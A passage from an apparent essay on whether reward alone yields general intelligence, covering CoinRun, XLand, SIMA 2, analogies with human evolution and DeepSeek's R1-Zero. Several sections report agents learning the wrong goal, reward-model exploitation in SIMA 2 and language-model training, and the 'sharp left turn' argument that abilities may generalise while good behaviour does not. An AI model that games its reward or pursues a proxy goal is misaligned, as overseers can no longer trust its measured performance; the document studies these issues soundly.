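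The number of levels an agent must train on before it can handle new ones depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those but only 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 mazes. Success on new levels also depends on the network. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, the weaker of two networks succeeded on 70.5% of new levels, about ten percentage points less than the other.

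In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, training on more levels improved agents' scores even on their training levels. Agents trained on 1,600 levels averaged 10.4 points on those levels, while agents trained on an unlimited supply averaged 16.0. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a larger set taught skills that the agents could use on the harder ones.

### Too many keys

Langosco and colleagues also used generated levels, but varied layouts weren't enough to teach their agents to look for the coin. In another test, the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although its estimate of future reward was highest just before it.

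Their experiment with keys and chests shows that an agent can also learn the wrong goal when the position of the right one varies. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

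Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure happens only after varied training, because an agent without it tends to memorise sequences of actions and can't pursue any goal competently in a new setting. More varied layouts therefore won't solve the problem by themselves. Training has to vary the relation between the reward and whatever the agent could mistake for it, for example by changing the number of keys per chest.

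*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a different remedy, for agents that plan by setting their own targets. A separate part of the agent evaluates each target and can reject any that the agent can't reach. This should help when a mistaken target is also unreachable, but in CoinRun the mistaken target is the end of the level, which is easy to reach.

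### A room without a ramp

DeepMind then varied the goal itself. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a generator of simulated 3D worlds with ramps, movable objects and up to three players. Goals combine simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives a description of its goal and a view from its player's position, and earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the goal is met. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

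After training on about 700,000 games, the final agent met its goal on at least one of 900 steps in 95% of the test tasks, all of which the researchers had kept out of training. The remaining tasks were impossible even for people, for instance because they required making an unwilling opponent hold an object. On a set of tasks designed by hand, the agent met its goal on an average of 585 steps, which is a better sign of competence than meeting it only once.

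Some of these tasks contained situations that the generator could not produce. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor, but there was no ramp, whereas training worlds always had a way up. The agent threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been a general habit of moving things around when nothing else worked, but the agent still made use of the lucky result.

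The agent failed completely at other tasks. It fell into a chasm, probably because the training worlds had no pits that a player couldn't climb out of. It couldn't build several ramps in a row. It failed to lead another player to a particular floor, even though that player was trying to stay close to it.

Stooke and colleagues trained the XLand agent for another 30 minutes on each of several hand-designed tasks and compared it with a new agent that had only those 30 minutes of training. The new agent averaged 9% of the 900 possible points, while the XLand agent averaged 39% before the extra training and 77% after it. The XLand agent also learned to lead the other player to the right floor. Training in XLand therefore gave the agent a large head start on tasks it could not yet do, which matters as much for general intelligence as succeeding on the first attempt.

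Training this agent took more than ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of tasks. Most random tasks were too hard or too easy for the agent to learn from, so the training software kept choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. The reward also discouraged exploration, because an agent that had met its goal could lose points by moving anything. Early in training, Stooke and colleagues therefore rewarded the agent for meeting a goal, then for undoing it, then for meeting it again. When they removed both the task selection and this alternating reward, agents learned nothing useful.

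### Learning from the first try

The XLand agent mostly had to succeed at a new task straight away. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained its successor, Adaptive Agent, to improve over several tries. They added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they touch and leave a purple cube. The agent often couldn't see these rules. It attempted each training task up to six times in a row, and it kept its memory between tries while the world reset.

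Reward then favours learning. Suppose only one of three possible pairs of objects produces what the agent needs. An agent that forgets everything between tries has a 1/3 chance each time, so it can expect one success in three tries. An agent that remembers has a 1/3 chance on the first try and a 2/3 chance on the second, and it is certain to succeed on the third, so it can expect two successes. Training on reward makes remembering more likely, and the resulting agent can learn a new rule without further change to its network.

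Adaptive Agent improved with practice on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the generator. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. Bauer and colleagues also found that agents trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion scored higher on new tasks than agents trained on tasks from a pool of 200 million, especially when the network was larger.

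XLand by then allowed more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks, so even 25 billion was a tiny fraction of them, and the agent can't have got through the test by memorising. Its limits still closely reflected its training. People could solve a task that required using one object to move another, but Adaptive Agent couldn't, and situations like this were extremely rare in XLand. Agents that had trained with up to six tries stopped improving after about thirteen. When Bauer and colleagues raised the maximum in training to 24 and lengthened the agents' memory, the agents kept improving for more than half an hour.

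Reward and varied tasks weren't sufficient here either. A simpler type of memory didn't produce this kind of learning, and choosing tasks at random worked much worse than choosing those at the edge of the agent's ability. The largest networks also had to start by imitating a smaller trained agent. Without that step, a network with 265 million parameters in its main part did worse than one with 23 million.

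### Is XLand one environment?

Any collection of tasks can formally count as one environment, so calling XLand a single environment doesn't settle whether it supports the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

One could object that the designers built the generality into the training. They told the agent its goal and changed that goal constantly, so only an agent that could pursue many goals would earn much reward. Adaptive Agent's reward likewise depended on learning new rules, so its ability to learn them was not a by-product. The imaginary pebble collector is different because nobody gives it a language task.

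This objection is right about the ability to switch goals, but it doesn't explain everything the agents did. Nobody rewarded the XLand agent for building a ramp, and hide-and-seek was not among its training games. The designers varied the tasks widely, but the agents learned more than a list of separate skills, because reward produced methods that worked across those tasks and sometimes slightly beyond them.

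A defender of the hypothesis could add that animals in nature also face many tasks without being told what they are. Even so, much of the credit would go to the environment. In both XLand projects, the reward was as simple as it could be, but the generator and the choice of tasks took a lot of design.

### Starting from what people have recorded

The agents in XLand learned from their own experience, or from earlier agents that had done so. Later agents for 3D worlds often started from a model that had already learned from human text and images. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays video games from the picture on the screen, using a simulated keyboard and mouse. The team started with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could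 check. Training covered ten worlds, seven of them commercial games.

The tests outside training used Minecraft and ASKA, two games that SIMA 2 had never played. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, which lacked Gemini, did so in two. Minecraft is a lenient test because Gemini's training data probably included a lot about it. ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, is a better test because it came out only in 2024. SIMA 2 clearly outperformed its predecessor there too.

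On their first attempts, people new to these games succeeded at about 19% of a selection of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a selection of ASKA tasks, and the SIMA Team thinks its agent is approaching that level. The team used first attempts because human players learned the basics within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners. The comparison therefore leaves out learning over repeated attempts, which Adaptive Agent's tests had measured.

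SIMA 2 also found its way around realistic streets and landscapes that another model, Genie 3, generated from descriptions. The team reports examples from these trials but no success rates, so the trials show that such transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

Gemini's general knowledge was not enough to make it competent in these worlds. Without training on games, the version of Gemini behind SIMA 2 completed 3.2% of the tasks in the ten training worlds, and a stronger version completed 7.0%. After training on games, SIMA 2 scored about 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics test and about 20% lower on a science test. These losses, which the team calls modest, show that an agent can get worse at something else as it becomes competent in more worlds.

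Because SIMA 2 learned from human records as well as reward, its first attempts at new games are weak evidence of what reward can do alone. A later experiment in ASKA isolates reward better. The team gave the agent a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, and used Gemini as a reward model to score videos of its attempts from 0 to 100. Without any new human demonstrations, the agent improved over successive rounds until it passed 50, the mark for success, across the whole set. On some tasks it outscored the human recordings used for comparison. The same scoring system provided both the reward and the results, so part of the gain may come from behaviour that raised Gemini's scores without improving performance on the tasks. The agent also began with all its earlier training, so the experiment shows only that reward can extend existing competence to a new world.

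Researchers have also used reward to find better ways of learning. In most reinforcement learning, a person writes the rule that turns experience into changes in the network. DiscoRL, which Oh and colleagues published in 2025, instead discovers that rule from agents' experience. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), the discovered rule matched or beat human-designed rules on Atari games, the survival game Crafter and Procgen, a collection of generated games that includes a version of CoinRun. As with AlphaZero, the method of learning carries over, rather than the skill of any one player. The 2026 paper leaves open whether a rule discovered in single-player settings will work alongside a teammate who is also learning.

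### What varied, and how far competence reached

| Agent | What varied in training | What it could then handle | Where it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | Positions in one game | Strong new opponents in that game | Other games, without new training |
| CoinRun agents | Layout of the level | New layouts | Coins in new places |
| XLand agent | Worlds, goals and other players | New goals, and a missing ramp | Chasms, and building several ramps |
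| Adaptive Agent | The same, plus hidden rules and repeated tries | Learning new rules within minutes | Using one object to move another |
| SIMA 2 | Ten worlds, on top of Gemini's training | Some tasks in unfamiliar games | 24 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task |

The agents could generally handle new values of whatever had varied in training, but they tended to fail when something changed that had always stayed the same. Comparing the rows is risky because the later agents also had larger networks and better training methods. Comparisons within each project are stronger evidence. Adding more levels in CoinRun, moving a few coins from their usual place and using a larger pool of XLand tasks all extended what agents could do while the reward stayed the same.

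The missing ramp is the clearest exception, but only a partial one, because the XLand agent had used ramps, slabs and the freezing gadget many times and only the need to combine them was new. A general agent would have to combine familiar tools in new ways often, and rely less on luck to do it.

These results support a limited version of the sufficiency claim, in which reward produces broad competence if the designer varies the right things and helps the agent learn from them. They don't test the stronger version, in which an agent with one fixed goal in one lasting world becomes generally intelligent. To test that, an experimenter could train an agent for years to do nothing but collect pebbles on a simulated coast, then measure whether it learned unrelated tasks faster than an untrained agent.

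## The analogy between human evolution and reinforcement learning

Some people think evolution was similar to training an agent for years only to collect pebbles on a simulated coast, an experiment nobody has run. For billions of years, natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants in one lasting world, and one result was humans, who can do algebra.

People draw three conclusions about AI from human evolution. Some think it proves that a simple objective can produce general intelligence. Some take it as a warning that an intelligent agent won't pursue the objective that shaped it. Others expect AI's abilities to jump suddenly, as human abilities did. It is possible to accept any one of these without the others, but all three depend on which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of machine learning.

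### Two ways to match the parts

When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, one algorithm chooses moves based on what is on the screen, and another adjusts the first so that it plays better. Human evolution also has two layers. The brain chooses what to do, and natural selection gradually changes the brain by changing the genome. So it seems natural to compare natural selection to the training run and a human being to the trained program.

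Byrnes proposes a different analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares natural selection to the engineers, the genome to the code they write, a human lifetime to the training run, and an adult to the trained program.

| In nature | If selection is the training run | If a lifetime is the training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection | The training algorithm | The engineers |
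| The genome | What training adjusts | The code, including the code that calculates reward |
| Learning in one lifetime | The trained program at work | The training run |
| What counts as reward | Fitness | Food, pain, company and so on |

If training is compared to natural selection, a single crude criterion produced general intelligence. If it is compared to a human lifetime, people become intelligent by learning from many different rewards, starting with a brain that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. The second comparison still suggests that learning from reward can lead to general competence, but it is poor evidence that reward *alone* does, because so much of that competence comes from the evolved brain and the choice of rewards.

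Byrnes also doubts that anyone will create general intelligence the way natural selection did. That would require an automated search to find the program and do most of the design work. The program would then have to be intelligent without the search still running, just as a person can work out a hard question without any further evolution. Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves, much as the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from birds but designed their own aircraft.

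Byrnes's best argument is that learning algorithms are poorly suited to automated search. Such a search works well for programs that need little computation but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. He thinks learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles, but running one can take weeks on a supercomputer, and a search would have to run it again and again.

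Later results have weakened this argument. In 2021 Byrnes could say that people had invented every learning algorithm his readers had heard of, but DiscoRL has since discovered a competitive one automatically. Adaptive Agent can learn new rules without further changes to its network, which largely fits the pattern Byrnes thought unlikely for general intelligence, at least within the agent's small world. But people still designed its network, memory and training, so natural selection did a larger share of the design work than any search in AI has so far.

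### One success in one world

The case for treating evolution as a proof goes like this:

1. Natural selection favoured organisms only for leaving descendants.
2. It produced humans, who are generally intelligent.
3. Therefore, a process with one simple criterion can produce general intelligence.

If humans are generally intelligent, which is disputed, their example is enough to show that evolution *can* produce general intelligence. "Reward is enough" makes the stronger conjecture that powerful learners in a rich environment *will* become generally intelligent. To judge that, we need to know how often it happens.

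Human-like intelligence is very rare in nature. Almost every living lineage has been through as much selection as ours, on the same planet, without acquiring it. Organisms also don't need intelligence to reproduce successfully. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites estimates of about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells and 10¹⁹ insects, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ people.

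A defender of the conjecture could reply that bacteria don't share our environment, because an agent's body counts as part of its environment and a bacterium's body allows it few choices. This is fair, but it implies that living on Earth isn't enough to make an environment rich. The history of life can't support the conjecture until someone specifies what does make an environment rich.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and that learning is worth less to an animal that will probably die young. Much of natural selection also acted on traits that have little to do with intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. An engineer can avoid many of these obstacles. Most lineages' failure to evolve human-like intelligence is therefore good evidence that fitness rarely favours it, but weaker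 evidence about whether it would emerge in an environment designed to reward it.

Even if one success proves that something is possible, it may have been extremely expensive. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, mostly in insects and other small animals. With a simple model that needs 1,000 calculations per second for each neuron, simulating a billion years of them within one year would take

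10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations per second

The fastest supercomputer at the time performed about 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom think clever engineering could greatly reduce the computation needed to simulate evolution, but they can't say whether the reduction would be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

### Only the winners can look back

Our own planet is also a biased sample. Whether intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life or one in a million, every species that wonders about the odds will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

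How much we can learn from our existence then depends on a philosophical dispute. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from a group of observers who actually exist, such as all intelligent beings. In a large enough universe, both hypotheses predict that such a being will find itself on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the odds stay even.

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. There would be 100,000 times as many intelligent species if intelligence evolved on one in ten planets rather than one in a million, so the odds become roughly 100,000 to 1 in favour of easy evolution. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. That seems a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't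 depend on the assumption.

The best evidence of how readily evolution produces intelligence comes from events that weren't necessary for our existence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants acquired impressive abilities on separate branches too. Humans would be here whether or not octopuses were clever, so the selection effect can't explain octopus intelligence.

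This evidence has limits. The wormlike ancestor already had a simple nervous system, which may have evolved by luck. An octopus's brain may work in a way that could never develop into anything like ours. No other species has reached the human level, although that may be partly because humans occupied the niche first and drove their closest relatives to extinction.

Timing provides another clue. Suppose that intelligence requires n "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing all n within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete them within the habitable period T, the share that do so by time t is therefore

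(t / T)ⁿ

Earth has used up about four-fifths of its habitable period. If evolving intelligent life takes one hard step, meaning a very unlikely event, 80% of the planets that ever succeed would have done so by this stage. The share falls to 21% with seven hard steps and about 1% with twenty. So human evolution could have depended on a few very unlikely events, but probably not on dozens.

The calculation gives almost no information about how lucky each event was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error and we hear only about those who succeed. Even if one lock would normally take a million years, those who succeed will have opened it in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average, because they had to open all five within the hour.

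*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes an alternative in which there were no hard steps. A long delay doesn't necessarily mean that something was improbable. Animals that breathe oxygen, for example, couldn't evolve until microbes had produced enough of it, which took hundreds of millions of years.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do "not cripple" the argument from evolution. They are right about the evolution of animals like crows and octopuses from animals with simple nervous systems, which happened independently in several lineages. But we have only one example of the last stretch, to human intelligence. The timing model is evidence that this stretch contained at most one hard step, but one very hard step would be enough to make human-like intelligence extremely rare.

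### A filter and a signal

Fitness and reward also work differently. An agent can learn from reward after every step, whereas an animal never receives fitness as a signal. Under natural selection, the genes of animals that leave more offspring become more common, but this doesn't show which of an animal's thousands of actions made the difference.

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward mainly strengthens whatever computations led to it. In many algorithms, the training software uses the reward to adjust the network that chooses actions, but the network never receives the reward as input. The agent could therefore get a lot of reward without having any concept of reward or wanting it.

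If Turner is right, reward and fitness both determine which behaviour survives without necessarily becoming the goal of that behaviour. But some reinforcement learners do pursue reward. Some programs predict the reward that each plan would bring and choose the plan with the highest prediction, and AIXI does so by definition. A learner might also come to pursue reward if thinking about reward had helped it succeed. So Turner's argument shows that we can't infer an agent's goal from its reward, but it doesn't show that no agent pursues reward.

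The more important difference is precision. Reward can strengthen a particular action within minutes, while selection can only keep or lose whole genomes. This may not matter much on a simple task. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, trained networks to balance a pole on a moving platform. One method adjusted a network according to its rewards, and the other copied the most successful networks with small random changes. Both produced networks that kept the pole up for the maximum of 1,000 steps.

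They then combined the two methods in a way that resembles biology more closely. In each generation, every network practised the task, and the ones that did best after practice had the most offspring. The offspring inherited their parent's connections as they were before practice, with small random changes. Nothing a parent learned could pass directly to its offspring, so selection favoured networks that were good at learning.

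This failed on the pole task. After 2,000 generations, the networks kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 steps before practice, no better than the 6.9 steps of an untrained network. On another task, the networks learned facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly. Selection again left them no better before practice, but they then mastered the facts in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not undergone selection.

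This example shows how evolution could supply a useful prior that isn't visible until an animal starts to learn. But a population of 100 networks, each practising for 100 passes in each of 4,000 generations, used 40 million passes to save each later learner about 1,450. Evolution would therefore reduce the total number of passes only after about 28,000 learners, which is a small number for a species but far more than an engineer who wants a single program would need.

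The experiment is weaker evidence about general intelligence. The networks evolved on the same facts they later had to learn, so it doesn't show whether they would have learned anything else faster. The faster learning also appeared on the task where training supplied the right answers, not on the one with rewards. eLife's editors called the evidence "incomplete". Still, the setup suggests that both versions of the analogy leave something out. Selection here gave the networks a better starting point for learning, rather than writing a learning rule, as engineers do, or producing a finished player.

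### Rats that worked for a light

If a lifetime corresponds to a training run, the genome should encode the reward function. It does encode part of that function, since nobody has to learn to dislike pain. But *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews evidence that animals also acquire new rewards as they learn.

It is hard to tell whether an animal wants something for itself or only as a way to get something else. In a 2005 experiment, Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a visual cue came before sugar water. They next paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill, so that the rats no longer valued it. They then let the rats press a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. The rats pressed it, even though they should have lost interest if they had wanted the cue only because it led to sugar.

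People may also learn from one another what to find rewarding. In a 2008 study, children aged three to five did a task and received a plastic disc for each correct answer. At first the discs made no difference to their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to earn them. After that, the discs improved their performance. Rigoli thinks the children had adopted other people's goal as their own, and considers studies like this the best evidence that such learning exists. The children may instead have wanted to be like their peers, in which case the discs were a means to an inborn social reward.

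These results complicate the comparison between a genome and an engineer's code. The reward function an engineer writes usually stays the same unless somebody changes it, but a rat's or a child's can change through experience. The results also make it harder to say that people became intelligent by maximising one fixed reward, because some of what people pursue depends on what happened to accompany their inborn rewards, and perhaps on what they saw others pursue.

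### Contraception

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, use evolution as a warning. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that natural selection shaped humans by a simple and exact criterion, the spread of their genes, including the copies their relatives carry. But humans don't try to spread their genes as widely as they can. Soares gives the example of contraception, which people use even though they know it means having fewer children. So training a mind by some criterion, however thoroughly, need not produce a mind that pursues it.

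The argument is sound when worded with "need not", because one example is enough to support that claim. It is much less clear that evolution shows what will *usually* happen. CoinRun is better evidence on that point because experimenters can repeat it and vary the conditions, for instance by moving a few of the coins in training.

Humans also faced a special obstacle to pursuing genetic fitness, because prehistoric people didn't have the concept and so couldn't care about it. Natural selection could only favour people who cared about things they could recognise, such as food, sex and children. An agent in CoinRun doesn't face this obstacle, because it can see the coin, but it may still learn the wrong goal.

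The warning also depends on which process we treat as the training run. If it is natural selection, a person with access to contraception is like a trained agent in a new environment. But if training happens within a lifetime, someone who grows up with contraception is a new agent with different training. We should then compare what a person found rewarding while growing up with what they value as an adult.

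Goals can drift away from the original reward within a lifetime, as well as over evolution. Most people would refuse a button that gave them endless pleasure if pressing it would kill a member of their family, so they don't simply pursue the reward itself. The rats in Parkinson's study also kept working for a cue after they stopped wanting the sugar that had made it valuable. The comparison with learning within a lifetime still looks more reassuring, because people who loved their dogs as children tend to go on liking dogs. Further experience can also reduce the drift, since rats stop working for such a cue after they have met it often enough without any inborn reward.

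*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), by Jacob Cannell, rejects this warning and draws the opposite conclusion. Cannell argues that evolution should be judged by its results, and that by any reasonable measure humans are an enormous evolutionary success. He scores their success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. In his account, hunger, sexual desire and love of children backed one another up, so humans succeeded even though each drive failed in many individuals. He adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out.

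One commenter replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common *relative* to other genes, not large populations, so a gene can spread even as it makes the population shrink. For example, suppose that organisms without a certain gene leave 1 − 0.3p offspring on average, where p is the share of the population that carries the gene, and that carriers leave 1.1 − 0.3p. Carriers always leave more offspring, so the gene spreads until every organism has it. By then each organism leaves only 0.8 offspring on average, and the population shrinks by a fifth every generation until it dies out.

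Cannell answered that the choice of measure doesn't affect his argument, because humans haven't failed by any of them. He also argued that selection between groups can work against genes like the one in the example. His answer is less convincing on the commenter's point about what people try to do. Many people knowingly choose to have fewer children than they could. A large population shows that human desires have been compatible with reproduction so far, but it doesn't show that people pursue it.

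The absence of ruins from failed technological species also gives Cannell's argument little support. As far as anyone knows, only one species on Earth has ever developed advanced technology, so there were no other attempts that could have failed. But contraception is less of a break with the past than the warning suggests. Cannell notes that something like condoms existed at least 5,000 years ago. People also limited their families by other means, including infanticide, and their desire for children always competed with other desires.

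This dispute is hard to settle because evolution has no written objective. An engineer can read in the code that the coin is worth 10 points, but biologists use "fitness" to describe the outcome of selection, and they can define it for genes, individuals or traits. Whether humans count as a success or a failure depends partly on which definition they choose, so evolution is a poor guide to how often machines will pursue the rewards their engineers wrote.

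### The jump in human abilities

The forecast of a sudden jump in AI ability is based on the speed of human progress. Brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Then, in a tiny fraction of that time and with little further change to their brains, people went from stone tools to spacecraft. By analogy, training might improve an AI gradually until it learned well enough to improve much faster than training was improving it. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". He expects the AI's abilities to carry over to new situations at that point, but not its good behaviour.

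Critics reply that the human jump had a specific cause that is largely absent from AI. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it disappears when they die. Only their genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes those genes very slightly each time. Human culture partly removed this obstacle, because people could teach their children some of what they had learned, and each generation could add to it.

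As a rough calculation, suppose a brain makes two small adjustments per second. Over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.3 billion, while natural selection adjusts the gene pool once. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what a person learns, it still passes on the equivalent of more than 100,000 adjustments per generation. These numbers are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that culture could progress much faster than genes.

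Byrnes points out that culture also started slowly. Sharing ideas and listening to others are of little use without each other, so early humans had little reason to start doing either. Once both habits existed, each made the other more valuable. An AI doesn't have to wait for this, because it can learn from what people have already written.

Engineers normally keep a trained network and build on it, rather than deleting it and starting again with one small change. If the human jump in ability came from no longer losing what each generation learned, it gives us no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. An ability can also seem to appear suddenly if nothing was selecting for it before. Natural selection wasn't favouring technology for most of the time that brains were evolving, whereas AI companies constantly measure the abilities they want.

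This is the most successful of the criticisms, because it explains the human case and gives us something to look for in machines. But some AI systems do forget much of what they learn. Adaptive Agent loses whatever it has learned about a task when it starts a new one. GPT-6 Astra also did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software preserved its reasoning. That gain from forgetting less was measured on one set of games, though, and is tiny compared with the effects of human culture.

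AI could also progress suddenly for other reasons. Systems that help with AI research could speed up the creation of better systems, which would help even more. Humans couldn't redesign their own brains, so evidence about how fast this process would go has to come from AI research rather than human history.

### Predictions for yeast and bacteria

Once we understand why something happened in evolution, we can ask whether the same cause is present in a machine. The analogy supports a prediction about the machine only if the cause is present, and in that case it may also suggest new predictions in both biology and AI.

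In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) applies ideas from machine learning to biology, treating natural selection as a learning algorithm and asking when it produces solutions that work in new situations. For example, an animal's nervous system might recognise only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or it might recognise features that snakes share. The second solution would protect the animal from a kind of snake its ancestors never met.

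Researchers used to expect that a learner with too many adjustable parameters would memorise its training data, including its random quirks, and do badly on anything new. That does happen when the learner has just enough parameters to fit the data exactly, because it then has essentially one way to do so. But when researchers add many more parameters, performance on new data often improves again. A very large learner has many ways to fit the same data, and training tends to find the simple, smooth ones.

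Frank applies this to the networks of genes that regulate one another. In his analogy, the connections between genes are the parameters, past environments are the training data, and a new environment is the test. Yeast has more complex gene regulation than most bacteria, so he predicts it should generalise better, and multicellular organisms better still. He also predicts that older regulatory circuits should cope better than recent ones with new conditions, because very large learners can go through a phase of memorising before they generalise.

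These predictions could be wrong, which makes them more useful than just saying that evolution is a kind of learning. Frank presents no new data, and the theory may not fully apply to evolution, because much of it concerns training that calculates which way to adjust each parameter, whereas natural selection works through random mutations. But Frank notes that simple solutions take up more of the space of possible settings, so even a blind search should find them more often, and this part of the theory may apply to evolution too. The prediction about older circuits looks like the better test, because biologists could compare circuits within one species, whereas yeast and bacteria differ in many other ways.

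Biologists have better evidence that variety encourages generalisation. Frank cites a 2008 study in which simulated circuits that evolved in varying environments did better in new ones. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015) shows that conditions which reduce memorising in machine learning also help simulated organisms evolve a more adaptable pattern of development. *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (2025) finds that selection favours generalists when different members of a population face different versions of an environment. CoinRun agents did much better on new levels when they had trained on a larger number of levels. In each case, a solution that suits only one environment does badly in the others, so training or selection tends to remove it.

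That shared cause makes the comparison informative, but only about modest generalisation. An animal that recognises unfamiliar snakes has generalised from its ancestors' experience, and an agent that finds its way through an unfamiliar level has generalised from its training. Neither example shows how much variety would be needed to progress from such abilities to algebra.

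## Language models trained further on reward

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Language models can already do algebra, and reward is part of their training, but they are hard to use as evidence about reward because they learn from a vast amount of human writing before they receive any reward. If such a model is competent at many things, that competence might come from the reward, the writing or both.

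In the first stage, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing text. As with the coin predictors, the loss on each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained this way on 14.8 trillion tokens. Knowing some mathematics, for example, helps a model predict the next line of a proof, so the model picks up a lot of knowledge that nobody set as a separate task.

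In the second stage, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Between the two stages, engineers often train the model to imitate worked examples from people or stronger models.

The reward can come from a simple check or from a reward model. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one, and in programming it can run the code against a set of tests. No such check exists for whether advice is helpful, so engineers use a reward model. A language model trained for long enough on a reward model's predictions tends to find and exploit their errors. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because more steps could lead to such exploitation. A checkable reward is harder to exploit, but it exists for only some of the tasks people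 do.

### Sixteen answers to each question

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reward without any worked examples in between. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It earned reward for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning and its final answer in the right places. Training then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards for the other answers to the same question:

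A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. Then A is about 1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. A model that succeeds on 10% of its tries has an 81% chance of at least one correct answer among 16, but a model that succeeds on 0.1% has only a 1.6% chance. So this method works only on questions that the model can already answer sometimes.

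R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its answers also became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how at this stage of training.

However, the "Zero" in R1-Zero's name refers only to the lack of worked examples in its further training. AlphaZero's network started from random numbers, whereas R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including step-by-step reasoning. Some of the web pages in that training data contained answers by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this exposure let the model produce plausible answers for reinforcement learning to select from.

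R1-Zero was also much better at some things than others. DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, with worked examples and reward models as well as checkable rewards:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Following exact instructions | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

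R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. Rewarding correct answers had made it strong at mathematics, but it did not work well as an assistant until DeepSeek trained for that too.

### Kings that count as ten

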